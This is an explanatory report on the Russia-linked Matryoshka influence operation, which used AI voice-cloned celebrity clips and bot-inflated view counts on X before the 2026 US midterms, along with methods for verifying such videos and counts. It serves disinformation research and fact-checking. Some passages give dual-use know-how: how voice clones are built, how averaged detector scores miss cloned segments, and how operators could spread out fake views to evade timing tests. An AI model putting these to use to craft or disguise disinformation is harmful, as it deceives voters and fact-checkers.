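# The Matryoshka bot network's inflated view counts on AI fake videos before the 2026 US midterms

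## What was reported in October 2026, and what Matryoshka is

On 16 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos on X (formerly Twitter) before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Bots accounted for much of the videos' apparent audience. The videos attacked the Democratic Party and its candidates, often through AI-made clips of actors and musicians such as Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher. Analysts linked them to Matryoshka, a Russia-linked influence operation (a coordinated effort to sway the public while hiding who is behind it) that has spread fake news items since at least the late summer of 2023.

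### Bots, views and reach

A bot, in this report, is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. It has a name and usually a picture, and it can do most of what a person's account can do, including posting, liking, reposting, replying and loading other accounts' posts. "Bot" can also mean a crawler, a program that search engines use to read web pages, and charts of internet traffic count crawlers as bots. People confused the two meanings in the same weeks, after Ukrainian forces struck data centres of Yandex, Russia's equivalent of Google. A chart of collapsing Yandex "bot" traffic circulated as proof that the strikes had silenced Russian trolls. Heer (2026), in *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus*, pointed out that the strikes had knocked out Yandex's crawlers, which have nothing to do with fake accounts on X. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the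 online network analysis company Graphika, examined the viral claims and found no notable decline.

The view count under a post on X is the number of times X displayed the post, not the number of people who saw it. Someone who scrolls past the same post three times can add three views, and bots can add views too. If 1,000 bots each load a post 200 times and X counts every display, the post shows 200,000 views without any person having seen it. Views that bots generate or that someone buys from a service are false views.

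Reach is the number of real people who saw a post. X doesn't publish this number, so investigators have to estimate it, and their estimates can be far below the view count. Mother Jones, a US magazine, thought one Matryoshka post had probably reached only a few thousand users, according to *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written comparison of 18 outlets' coverage of the story. The inflated view counts in that coverage were as high as about 200,000.

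### Who found it

Most people who heard of the finding got it second- or third-hand. Bloomberg's feature appeared under the headline *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms*. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quoted its opening the same day, including the statement that "scores of other clips" made false allegations of corruption and impropriety against Democratic candidates. Also that day, *Bloomberg* (2026), from the Moscow business radio station BFM.ru, told Russian readers that social media analysts had tied the posts to a state-backed operation. A week later, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) detailed the view counts, which could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then stop.

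A small number of researchers are behind this coverage. The Stochastic Parrot traces the observation about the view counts, through the business site Moneycontrol, to Antibot4Navalny, also known as Bot Blocker. The New Arab describes it as an anonymous volunteer group that tracks Russia-related influence operations. The group was the first to flag the midterm videos and supplied the material for some of the September reporting on them. Many outlets were repeating this one source, so the number that carried the story is weak evidence for it.

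Earlier research on the Swedish election offers some separate support. In August 2026, two months before Bloomberg's feature, Saman Nazari of the campaign group Alliance4Europe and Julia Smirnova of the German research centre CeMAS examined Matryoshka posts about that election. Antibot4Navalny had also reported on those videos, but Nazari and Smirnova took their own figures from Meltwater, a commercial social media monitoring tool. They concluded in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that inauthentic accounts probably produced a substantial share of the apparent reach, so the inflation was not new in October.

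### From the first clips to the vote

The American campaign ran for about eight weeks. Other Russian operations targeted the same election, and the timeline includes them because news reports often mention them alongside this campaign.

- Early September: the first AI-made celebrity clips appeared on X, by Bloomberg's account.
- 11 and 12 September: at least eight posts on X carried two celebrity videos each, all under the CNN logo. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described these 16 videos on 14 September, on the basis of information and links from Antibot4Navalny.
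- By 12 September: the US news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, had reported on the clips. A hostile column of that date, Greenfield (2026), in *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, seized on the channel's own remark that the most popular posts had drawn "just dozens of interactions".
- 17 September: fake clips were now circulating of Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter who had covered the campaign, in which she seemed to retract her story. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, reported them.
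- 7 to 9 October: more than 50 fake personas on X posted in three synchronised waves, partly on US politics. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), from a company that investigates online manipulation, identified them as the work of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation.
- 16 October: Bloomberg published its feature on the view counts.
- 20 October: videos on X baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed them to a third operation, Storm-1516, as Meduza relates from NBC News.
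- 21 October: Politico reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on intelligence committees, had received a classified report on Russian interference. It described Moscow's use of AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and in the elections. US agencies had found no proven attempt to hack voting systems or campaign networks.
- 28 October: the Associated Press reported on a further set of videos, likely Russian, that misused real people's names and photographs to malign two Democratic Senate candidates. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) carried the story.
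- 3 November: Americans voted.

The start date is slightly uncertain. The Insider counted posts from 11 and 12 September, but MS NOW had published a story by the 12th, so the first clips probably went up somewhat before then.

Someone reading only the headlines could mistake the Talarico video for Matryoshka's work. It came from Storm-1516, which researchers have linked to Russian military intelligence, so its 1.3 million views don't show whether Matryoshka's audience is large or small. Microsoft was already treating the two as separate groups in September 2024, when it named Storm-1516 and Storm-1679 (its label for Matryoshka) as the sources of videos against Kamala Harris, as Salon (2024) reported. Doppelgänger is a third operation, which specialises in cloned news websites. The US Department of Justice has attributed it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura.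 Alethea counted it as the second Russian operation to target the midterms, after Matryoshka.

### How the operation got three names

Different investigators found the operation in the first half of 2024 and named it separately. The French news agency AFP published first, in January, working with Antibot4Navalny. AFP's report, which Kyiv Post carried, followed an X account named "Kathe" that contacted dozens of major French media outlets within a few hours, including Paris Match, Le Figaro and Le Parisien. The account went quiet for two weeks, then returned with a picture of graffiti, supposedly from Los Angeles, that showed Ukrainian President Zelensky as a homeless man begging. A different account then asked newsrooms to verify the picture. With information from Antibot4Navalny, AFP identified scores of accounts making the same kind of request.

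Antibot4Navalny named the bot network Matryoshka, after the Russian dolls that fit one inside another. According to The Insider, the name refers to how the bots hide behind one another and pass false stories through layers of accounts and platforms, which makes the origin hard to find.

The second name dates from June 2024, when the Finnish software company CheckFirst published a report on what it called "Operation Overload". The name refers to what the accounts do to the people they contact. CheckFirst found that the operators had approached more than 800 research and media organisations since at least August 2023. In the same month, Microsoft used the label Storm-1679 in a report on Russian efforts against the Paris Olympics. Microsoft's report made one early fake famous, a phoney Netflix documentary that disparaged the International Olympic Committee and used an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's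 voice as narrator. WYSU (2024), a US public radio station, also described the documentary. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), from the security company Recorded Future, treats all three names as labels for one operation.

None of the names identifies a person or an office. Nazari and Smirnova wrote in August 2026 that it was still unknown who runs Matryoshka, although researchers broadly agree that it serves Russian interests.

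### Fakes sent to the fact-checkers

The first investigators were struck that Matryoshka sent its fakes to fact-checkers, since propagandists normally try to keep fakes away from them. A French government report on the Vie publique website describes how the network worked on X from at least September 2023. One group of accounts, the "seeders", posted a fake. A second group, the "quoters", then shared that post in replies to media outlets, public figures and fact-checking teams. A quoter might pose as a concerned citizen who had found something odd and wanted a professional to check it.

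The operators also used email, and they put QR codes in their material so that recipients could seem to "verify" a story by scanning one. Recorded Future believed this was meant to use up the time of people who would otherwise be exposing Russian disinformation, and to get the false stories into respectable outlets, even if only as denials. The operators had some early success. CheckFirst found 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the operation's fakes, and The New Arab found two cases where the campaign had disrupted the work of fact-checking outlets. France 24's *Anti-Ukraine trolls use 'Operation Matryoshka' campaign to spread fake news* (2024) likewise described the method as a way to divert journalists' attention.

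By 2026 the accounts' roles had changed. In the Swedish case, a seed account still published the video, and its post tagged news organisations directly. The second set of accounts, whose role had been to send fakes to newsrooms, inflated the numbers on these posts with likes, reposts and views. The older tactic also continued. According to Nazari and Smirnova, someone sent the same Swedish videos to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation.

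### Election after election

Matryoshka's operators began with a heavy emphasis on Ukraine, and have since moved from one election to the next, sometimes within days.

The operators first targeted France, where they tried to undermine the July 2024 elections and that summer's Paris Olympics. Recorded Future judged that both efforts failed to attract significant attention on social media or in the press.

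From August 2024 they turned to the US presidential election, with at least four times as much material against Harris as against Donald Trump. In the last hours before the vote, fake FBI and news videos claimed election fraud. DFRLab, a US group that researches disinformation, found in its *Investigation* (2024) that a Chinese bot network was amplifying the videos.

In Germany they targeted the 2025 federal election and then the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin, where they invented allegations against little-known regional politicians.

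In *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, Biro attributed to Matryoshka more than 100 TikTok accounts aimed at Moldovan voters. The accounts published almost nothing but AI-generated videos, about 2,000 in total, with claims that the European Union was attacking the Orthodox religion and that the authorities would cancel the elections. The Insider reported that Matryoshka also targeted Armenia's 2026 election.

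On 18 August 2026, less than a month before Sweden's parliamentary election, the operators released at least six videos against the governing parties, Ukraine, Ukrainian refugees and Germany. Each imitated a different news organisation: Dagens Nyheter, TVP World, AFP, Der Spiegel, Euronews and DW. Two days later they added a seventh, which called Russian election interference a myth made up by ruling parties. X had removed the videos by 24 August.

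By then the operators were already targeting the 2027 French presidential election with fake reports about the candidate Gabriel Attal. Early in September they returned to Germany and attacked a German-Ukrainian plan to build 5,000 long-range drones. Lautman (2026), a commentator on Russian operations, noted in the newsletter *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that much of that month's material about Germany was in English, and that the operators pushed it at pro-Trump accounts in the United States, which passed it on to large followings, often without knowing where it came from.

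## Identifying the fake videos

The midterm clips are either celebrity clips or fake news items. A celebrity clip shows a famous person who seems to speak against the Democrats, so an investigator has to find out whether the person ever said those words. A fake news item has no celebrity and uses captions and edited footage to imitate a short television report about a candidate. In that case, the investigator has to find out whether the supposed outlet ever published the story.

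### The celebrity clips

The Insider named nine of the people in the 16 clips of 11 and 12 September: Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Lea Thompson, Eric Roberts, Alyson Hannigan, Jeri Ryan, Melora Hardin and Ed Begley Jr. The CNN logo appeared in the top left corner, according to the MS NOW report that Greenfield quoted. The hashtags were #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

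Most of the scripts follow one formula. The celebrity has supposedly learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that voting for them is out of the question. The fake celebrity then accuses them of using children "for their own purposes", supporting "the Zelensky regime", promoting hormone therapy, turning people away from family and faith, and being corrupt. Every clip ends with an appeal to share it and to reject the party's candidates. Lautman found that the operators' fakes about the German-Ukrainian drone plan, from a few days earlier, all ended by claiming that Chancellor Merz's party was nearing a historic low and asking viewers to pass the video on "by any means". An investigator who transcribes a few clips can use such stock phrases to recognise new fakes.

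Some clips also made false claims about individual candidates. The Insider described one, about Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, in two different ways. In its first report, *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), Cooper supposedly wants to bring another 15 million migrants into America. The English article two days later has him calling for 12 to 15 million more immigrants as necessary for cheap groceries. These are probably two versions of the same sentence, but checking whether Cooper ever said something similar requires the exact words from the clip itself.

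Summaries can also misstate what a clip asks viewers to do. According to MS NOW's headline text, the actors told people to "vote Republican". Greenfield objected that none of the videos seemed to promote voting for Republicans. The Insider's description supports his objection, since it mentions only appeals to reject Democrats.

The dates of the De Niro and Cher clips are less clear. Bloomberg gave De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher as its examples and dated the first celebrity clips to early September. Meduza reported that Antibot4Navalny had warned about all three in early September, but the article it linked to names only Roberts and "other celebrities". The De Niro and Cher clips could therefore belong to the first 16 or to a later batch. Anyone cataloguing the videos would do best to leave the date of first posting blank for these two until someone produces the posts.

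The evidence for the fake retractions attributed to MS NOW journalist Brandy Zadrozny is thin. Shalev reported them in a newsletter but did not say how many there were or quote from them.

### The fake news items

*俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Sydney Morning Herald's coverage, has the best description of the other clips. One, with the ABC News logo, is a false report that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, paid to subscribe to a model on OnlyFans, an adult platform. Another, with the CBS News logo, is a false report that the US tax authority found that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia owned eight undeclared properties. The OnlyFans clip is separate from the sexual assault videos about Talarico, which belong to Storm-1516.

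The operators targeted many races, not just a few close ones. According to 黃, Bloomberg found attacks on Democrats in 29 of the 36 contests for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate. The operators posted five to ten clips a day, at fixed times, each less than a minute long.

The operators often choose a logo that suits the story. For the drone fakes, which included a claim that Merz had stolen €700 million meant for Ukraine, they used the branding of Handelsblatt, the Financial Times, Bloomberg, Politico and The Economist, several of which are business publications. Investigators should record each clip's logo and its exact design, because an outdated logo or the wrong typeface can expose a fake. An accurate logo doesn't show that a clip is real, since anyone can copy one from a real broadcast.

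### How the operators make a clip

Shalev and Lautman both say the operators made the celebrity clips by taking real footage of the actor, replacing the sound and adding CNN's logo. Shalev specifies that the new sound was a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

To make a fake video with a cloned voice, the operator collects a recording of the person speaking, such as an interview. Software extracts the features that make the voice recognisable and uses them to generate speech from any script. The operator then adds this audio to footage of the person talking to the camera. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told AFP for an article in Digital Journal that as little as two minutes of speech was enough to clone a voice. He said software can also alter the mouth in the video to match the new words.

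It isn't clear whether the makers of the midterm clips also altered the footage around the mouth. Shalev and Lautman mention only changes to the sound. Bloomberg called the clips "AI-fabricated", and a fact-check by the Austrian news agency APA, *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms*, described them as manipulated with AI, but both descriptions would fit either method. Because the method affects which checks will work, it helps to judge the picture, voice and logo separately. In these clips, the voice and logo are false, while the footage is real but may have been altered around the mouth.

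Greenfield argued that voice cloning is now so easy that the clips "could just as easily" have come from a teenager with a powerful gaming PC. He's right about the method, since nothing in the picture or sound of such a clip identifies a Russian operation. The Insider relied instead on Antibot4Navalny's evidence about the accounts that posted the clips. AFP Fact Check, as quoted by The Stochastic Parrot, wrote cautiously that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka.

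### From one cloned narrator to several clips a day

In 2024 the operation's best-known use of AI was a clone of Tom Cruise's voice, which narrated the fake Olympics documentary. A year later the operation was using AI routinely. In June 2025 CheckFirst published a second study of the operation, with Reset Tech, a London non-profit that tracks disinformation. The researchers counted 230 different pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to about 65. The pieces included images, videos, QR codes and fake websites. The operators had made most of the later ones with the help of AI tools that anyone can use online, often for free.

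The researchers identified one of the tools as probably Flux AI, an image generator by the German company Black Forest Labs. SightEngine, an automatic detector, gave a 99 per cent likelihood that it had produced fake pictures of Muslim migrants rioting and starting fires in Berlin and Paris. The researchers also found an earlier video made with the same method as the midterm clips. In it, Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The operators had cloned her voice and used real footage from the university's YouTube channel, in which she was talking about a prize she had won.

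The 2026 reporting describes a faster pace and more famous faces, but little that is technically new. Five to ten clips a day would be 150 to 300 a month, at least twice the rate in CheckFirst's study. The comparison is rough because CheckFirst counted distinct items of every type over nine months, while 黃 gives a daily output of videos and doesn't say how many weeks the operators kept it up.

### Finding the source footage

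If an operator has laid a new voice over an old interview, the original probably still exists, and finding it is the strongest check. The investigator takes several still frames from the clip and searches for matching images online with a tool such as Google Lens. Clothes, background and camera angle show whether a result comes from the same recording. The investigator then plays the two versions side by side. If the gestures match but the words differ, one of the soundtracks is false, and an earlier upload on an official channel will usually show which.

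This can also settle whether someone altered the mouth. Identical lip movements in both versions mean that the operator changed only the sound.

A failed reverse image search is weak evidence that a video is fake. Operators can crop the frame, mirror it, or cover part of it with captions and a logo, and a long interview may be online with only its thumbnail indexed. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) combines a failed search with other evidence. In October, Sarah Thompson examined pictures that seemed to show Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in a bunny costume and a low-cut dress. Google Lens found no copy from a verified source, which would fit either invented pictures or private photographs. Thompson also used a detector called Hive Moderation, which rated all the images as highly likely to be AI-made.

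Some deceptive celebrity videos have no earlier version to find, because the celebrity recorded the message to order. The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* describes seven such videos that Microsoft found. Someone apparently used sites such as Cameo, where celebrities record personal greetings for a fee, to ask American actors to plead with a "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. A Russia-aligned group then doctored the recordings so that they seemed to address Volodymyr Zelensky.

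In September 2023 a TikTok account published a similar collection aimed at Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, under the title "Hollywood Celebrities' Urgent Appeal to Maia Sandu". According to DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* (2024), Dolph Lundgren, Lindsay Lohan, the rapper Xzibit and others greeted Sandu warmly and then called for her overthrow. Eric Roberts was among them, and he also appeared in the CNN-branded clips three years later. An investigator examining a new Roberts clip would have to consider that it might be a commissioned message as well as a doctored interview. In a commissioned message the face and voice can both be real, but the actor has been misled about whom he is addressing.

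### Looking for the item at the named outlet

The CNN, ABC and CBS logos on the fake videos imply that those broadcasters produced them, which anyone can check. Investigators can search the outlet's website, video channels and social media accounts, then ask its press office. For American television, they can also search recorded broadcasts in the Internet Archive's TV News Archive. AFP used the archive in November 2024 to debunk a forged picture of CNN's election coverage that people were sharing as proof of cheating, according to The GDELT Project's *AFP Fact Check* (2024).

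Failing to find the item doesn't quite prove it never existed, since outlets delete pages and don't put every broadcast online. The absence is stronger evidence when the story is major. If the tax authorities had caught a sitting senator hiding eight properties, CBS would have published more than one short video and its competitors would have followed. A brief celebrity interview could disappear more easily. In the Zadrozny case, the place to look is MS NOW's own website, because a newsroom that withdraws a story normally says so on its page.

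Finding a matching broadcast can also mislead. In June 2024 a clip circulated in which CNN's political analyst David Chalian presented poll results after a presidential debate and seemed to insult Michelle Obama. Someone searching for the broadcast would have found a real one from the same day in which Chalian presented polls. But Penner (2024) established in *No, CNN’s David Chalian didn’t call Michelle Obama “Big Mike” on air* that he was discussing polls from before the debate, and CNN confirmed that someone had added fake audio.

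A fake video of Secretary of State Marco Rubio worked the same way. It added a fake voice to a real CNN interview, promising to persuade Elon Musk to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service. AFP compared the clip with CNN's broadcast and found no such threat, according to The GDELT Project's *AFP*. Both fakes used real broadcasts, so someone had to compare the words to expose them.

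### Listening to the voice and watching the mouth

If the search for the original fails, the clip itself may still show signs of being fake. These are easier to notice when the sound and picture are checked separately. Listening with the picture hidden can reveal a voice that never pauses for breath, stresses words oddly or keeps the same pace throughout. It can also reveal background noise that doesn't fit the setting, as when an actor on a busy red carpet sounds as if she were in a recording studio. Lip movements are easier to follow with the sound off. English speakers close their lips for *p*, *b* and *m*, so if a speaker's lips stay open at the start of "pedophile", someone has probably changed the audio.

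Checking whether the lips match the speech is the least reliable of the manual checks. Upload faults can put sound and picture out of sync, and a real interview that has been compressed several times may look and sound artificial. A fake can also pass, because the software that Farid described is made to fit lips to new words, and an editor can cut away from the face at awkward moments. A clip of less than a minute also contains little speech to judge. It is therefore worth looking for the source footage whether the match is good or bad.

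### Automatic detectors

An automatic detector is a program trained on real and synthetic examples that scores how likely a new file is to be synthetic. Many detectors work on images, and these suit pictures that are entirely AI-made, like the fake Ocasio-Cortez photographs.

An image detector can mislead its user when a video combines untouched footage with a cloned voice. The detector examines only the frames, which came from a camera, so it correctly returns a low score. Someone in a hurry may then take "probably not AI" to apply to the whole clip. Extracting the soundtrack and submitting it to a detector built for speech addresses this problem.

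Music under the voice, heavy compression and short samples all leave a speech detector less to analyse, and it may miss clones made with newer programs than those it was trained on. It can also miss cloned speech mixed with real speech if it averages its scores over the whole clip. For example, if eight seconds of a 40-second clip are cloned and score 0.95, while the 32 real seconds score 0.05, the average is (8 × 0.95 + 32 × 0.05) / 40 = 0.23, which looks like a pass. Reporting a separate score for each short segment would expose the cloned part.

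Even a perfect detector would also miss some deceptions, such as a human impersonator or a misused Cameo greeting. For these reasons, a detector's score is best used to support other evidence. In the Rubio case, a media forensics expert who assessed the voice for AFP said it appeared to be AI-generated, but the comparison with the aired interview was stronger evidence.

### Saving the post

An investigator who finds a post should save it before checking anything else. X removed the Swedish election videos within six days, and once a post is gone, nobody can confirm what it looked like or who published it.

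A useful record contains:

- the post's address, and the name and handle of the account;
- the full text, with its hashtags and any news organisations it tags;
- the video file itself;
- the time of posting and the time of saving, both with a time zone;
- the views, likes, reposts and replies at the time of saving.

Lead Stories linked to a copy of the post with the Ocasio-Cortez pictures in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of web pages. The copy's address includes the time of capture, 20261012181929, which means 18:19:29 Universal Time on 12 October 2026. Because an independent organisation holds the copy, readers don't have to trust the investigator's screenshot, which anyone could forge.

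That time stamp is easily mistaken for the time of posting, which may be hours or days earlier. Archived copies of social media posts also often lack a working video, so someone has to download it separately. A single copy records the view count at only one moment. If a post gained 200,000 views in its first hour and none afterwards, a copy from the next day would show only the total. To see that the count jumped and then stopped, someone has to save it every few minutes from the start and again over the following days.

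Readers have to rely on others to identify the first 16 clips. The Insider had links to the original posts but did not publish them, to avoid helping the fakes spread.

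## Testing whether a view count is real

X doesn't publish which accounts loaded a post, so outsiders test a view count by comparing the public numbers under the post and watching how they change. Real people usually raise several of these numbers at once, while bots may raise only one. Most of the checks below rely on that difference.

### What X counts as a view

According to X's help page *About view counts*, anyone who is logged in and sees a post adds a view, whether the post appears in the home feed, in search results or on a profile. They don't have to follow the author. Authors add views by looking at their own posts, and someone who opens a post on the web and then on a phone adds two. According to *Metrics*, an older X page for software developers, a view counts if any part of the post is visible on the screen, so someone who scrolls past the top edge of a video without stopping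 adds a view.

Bots can do the same. X may well discard some automated views before it updates the total, but its definitions don't mention such a filter or any limit on how many views one account can add.

Videos also have a play count, separate from the post's view count. NewsWhip's *What's in a view?* (2017) quoted Twitter's rule at the time, which required at least half of the video to be in view for two seconds. X may have changed that since. The play count is stricter than the post count in this respect, but it can be much larger because X adds up the plays from every post that contains the same video. If three posts share one video and each brings in 50,000 plays, looking up the play count through any of them will give 150,000. An investigator should therefore record which count a figure refers to.

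X shows some useful figures only to the account's owner. These include the split between paid and unpaid views, which is available for 30 days, and the number of people who played a video through to each quarter of its length. X's *Engagement API*, a paid service for businesses, can even return a post's views hour by hour for the past year, but the account's owner has to authorise the request. The operators of a bot network won't do that. Outsiders have to build the history themselves by reading the public total again and again. Software can do this, since X now lists the view count among its public metrics. (The older developer page describes it as private, which could mislead someone who finds that page first.)

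### What the researchers measured in October

The October finding included a jump to as many as 200,000 views in an hour, followed by a sudden stop. According to Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's feature, the posts also drew almost no likes or reposts, despite having tens to hundreds of thousands of views.

Neither Meduza nor The Stochastic Parrot reports how many posts Antibot4Navalny followed, how often the group read the counts, or how many posts fitted the pattern. "Almost no" likes could mean three or 300. There is also no list of posts with times and readings, which another researcher would need to repeat the work. Meduza refers to both posts and clips gaining views, so it isn't certain which of X's two counts the group recorded, although the count under the post is the more natural interpretation.

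"Up to 200,000" views is a maximum, and a typical post may have had far fewer. A count that seems to have stopped entirely may still be rising slowly, because X abbreviates large numbers on the screen. A post that goes from 200,000 to 200,040 views can show "200K" both times. X's developer interface returns the exact number, so it's the better source for tracking small changes.

Even so, the description is specific enough for anyone to test a new post against it. In an invented example with numbers chosen to resemble the reported pattern, an account with 500 followers posts a video. The video has 200,000 views after one hour and 200,300 after 24 hours. It has 15 likes.

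### The shape of the count over time

A simple way to describe the shape is the first-hour share, which is views after one hour divided by views after 24 hours. The invented post had 200,000 views after one hour and 200,300 after 24 hours, so its first-hour share is 99.85 per cent.

The best comparison comes from Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*. In January 2023, days after Twitter had opened view counts to researchers, they collected every tweet, except retweets, from randomly chosen seconds of the day and tracked the view counts. For one set of 21,685 tweets, they took 99 readings each in about half an hour. For a smaller set of about 5,000, they took 1,000 readings each over eleven hours and another after a day.

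On average, views arrived fastest 72 seconds after posting, and the rate then dropped steeply. The median tweet still needed 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first-day views, so more than half of the tweets more than doubled their view counts between one hour after posting and the end of the first day. The invented post's count grew by 0.15 per cent over the same period.

A weakness of this comparison is that most tweets in the study got very few views. The median had seven views after half an hour, only about one in 200 had more than 1,000, and the most viewed had 43,870. The study is therefore limited evidence of how a post behaves when it really gets 200,000 views in an hour. Such a post would probably keep gaining views for longer than a small one, because more people would have reposted it, but that's a guess.

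Real view counts can also level off early. Among tweets with more than 50 views, Pfeffer and colleagues found some that kept climbing and others that quickly reached a ceiling. They assumed that the tweets that levelled off had stayed within a small part of the network and received few or no retweets. An early ceiling is ordinary at 80 views but much harder to explain at 200,000, because a post that has reached that many people has spread beyond its small part of the network.

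Between the first day and the third, about 30 per cent of the tweets gained no views, and the view counts of another 36 per cent rose by no more than a tenth. An investigator who finds a post on its second day therefore learns almost nothing from a counter that isn't moving. The informative readings are those from the first few hours. One reading a minute for the first two hours and one an hour for the rest of the day would be enough. Tracking a few ordinary posts from the same time with the same software would also help, because if all the counts freeze together, the fault is in the software or at X.

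An operator who knows about this test can get round it by spreading the views out. At 140 views a minute, bots would deliver 201,600 in a day, and the first-hour share would be about 4 per cent, which would look less suspicious than most real posts. Matryoshka's operators, or whoever supplies them, already knew how to do this with reposts in 2025. In *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, described what appeared to be two bot networks on X, one that made all its reposts of a post within the same minute and another that made one repost per minute for hours.

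Plotting the view count over time is a better test than checking the share of views that came in the first hour. Views delivered at a steady rate form a straight line. Real audiences rarely produce one, because interest in a post fades and people go to sleep.

### The engagement ratio

The engagement ratio is the number of likes, reposts and replies divided by the number of views. The example gives only likes, so its ratio is 15 / 200,300, or about 0.07 likes per 1,000 views.

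*X (Twitter) Stats 2026* (Oestreicher, 2026) provides a baseline from Metricool, which sells software for managing social media accounts. The baseline covers 1,123,528 posts from 15,116 accounts. In 2025 the average post had 2,711 views, 32.89 likes, 6.67 reposts and 2.56 replies. That is about 12 likes per 1,000 views, roughly 160 times the rate of the invented post. At Metricool's average rates, a post with 200,300 views would have about 2,400 likes, 490 reposts and 190 replies.

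The real gap is probably smaller, because the accounts in the sample are mostly creators and brands that care enough about their numbers to use a management tool, and their followers may be unusually willing to press "like". A post that X shows to 200,000 strangers will probably get fewer likes. But even with a tenth as many, it would have about 240, compared with 15 on the invented post.

A political video could also get few likes because viewers dislike it, but those viewers would tend to reply. If 200,000 Americans had really watched a fake Julia Roberts accuse the Democrats of using children, some would have argued about it under the post, and others would have pointed out that the video was fake. A lack of replies is therefore at least as informative as a lack of likes, and investigators should record both.

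People who use other baselines need to check which actions they count. Twitter's *Interpreting the metrics* also defines an engagement rate as engagements divided by views, but it counts link clicks, hashtag clicks and "media views" as engagements. By that definition, a video that people play but don't respond to can have a high engagement rate. Outsiders can't see most of those actions, so a fair comparison uses only likes, reposts and replies.

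The timing of the counts can also distort this test. ISD published a screenshot of a Matryoshka post on X with few reposts, and explained that X had since removed many of the apparent bots that had interacted with it. Someone who first saw the post after the removal might have concluded that the operators hadn't faked any reposts. Likes and views should be recorded at the same time, ideally soon after the post appears.

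A normal ratio of likes to views doesn't prove that the views are real, either. In the Swedish campaign, the bots added likes and reposts as well as views. The shortage of likes in October made the false views easier to spot, but the operators can presumably correct it. If they do, investigators will have to examine the accounts behind the likes.

### Followers and earlier posts

A post's view count is usually related to its author's follower count. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) divided views by followers to look for signs that X's recommendation system hides or favours some posts. They used two large collections of posts, one about the war in Ukraine and one about the 2024 US presidential election.

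Election posts without a link had a median of 0.056 views per follower. At that rate, a post from an account with 500 followers would get 28 views. The invented post has 400 views per follower, about 7,000 times the median. Posts that linked to news outlets had a median of 0.012, so the baseline should come from posts of the same kind.

This is the weakest of the tests, although 7,000 is the most dramatic number in the example. A high value is little more than a reason to look more closely at a post, since some posts by obscure people do go viral. The values in the study spanned nine orders of magnitude, and they differed widely even between two very famous accounts, with a median of 0.132 for Donald Trump and 0.030 for Kamala Harris. The topic and period also matter. Posts without links in the Ukraine collection had a median of 0.246, more than four times the figure for the election.

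The account's own history is usually more helpful. Suppose that its last twenty posts got between 10 and 40 views each, the video got 200,000, and the next post got 12. Something outside the account's normal audience produced those views. If it was a large account that reposted the video, the repost should be easy to find. If nobody can find one, and the account also gained no followers that day, false views become more likely. (This means saving the follower count at the start, which people tend to forget.)

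An account whose every post gets close to 200,000 views, whatever the subject, is also suspicious, because it may be buying the same package of views each time. But similar counts can have a cause other than purchased views, particularly when they are low. Galeazzi and colleagues found clusters of posts with similar views per follower, many of them from accounts the platform had labelled as automated, and suspected that its algorithm was limiting those accounts' visibility.

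New accounts have no history to compare a view count against, and an operator can add fake followers to make the count look normal. With four million fake followers, 200,000 views would come to 0.05 per follower, almost exactly the median.

### More likes than views on TikTok

In 2025, ISD reported a different mismatch on TikTok, where some Matryoshka accounts had more likes than views. It called this "usually an indicator of artificial engagement", and its report included a screenshot of one post with nearly ten times more likes than views. Matryoshka's operators had begun posting on TikTok in late May, and by the end of June ISD had identified more than 60 accounts there. Later retellings have slightly exaggerated the mismatch.

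Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation "Matryoshka" is losing impact on social media* summarized ISD's finding as "TikTok videos that had 10 times more likes than views", but ISD reported roughly that ratio for only one post. For the other accounts, ISD reported only that likes exceeded views. It also described a TikTok account that posted twice and received no views, likes or followers, so the operators didn't boost everything.

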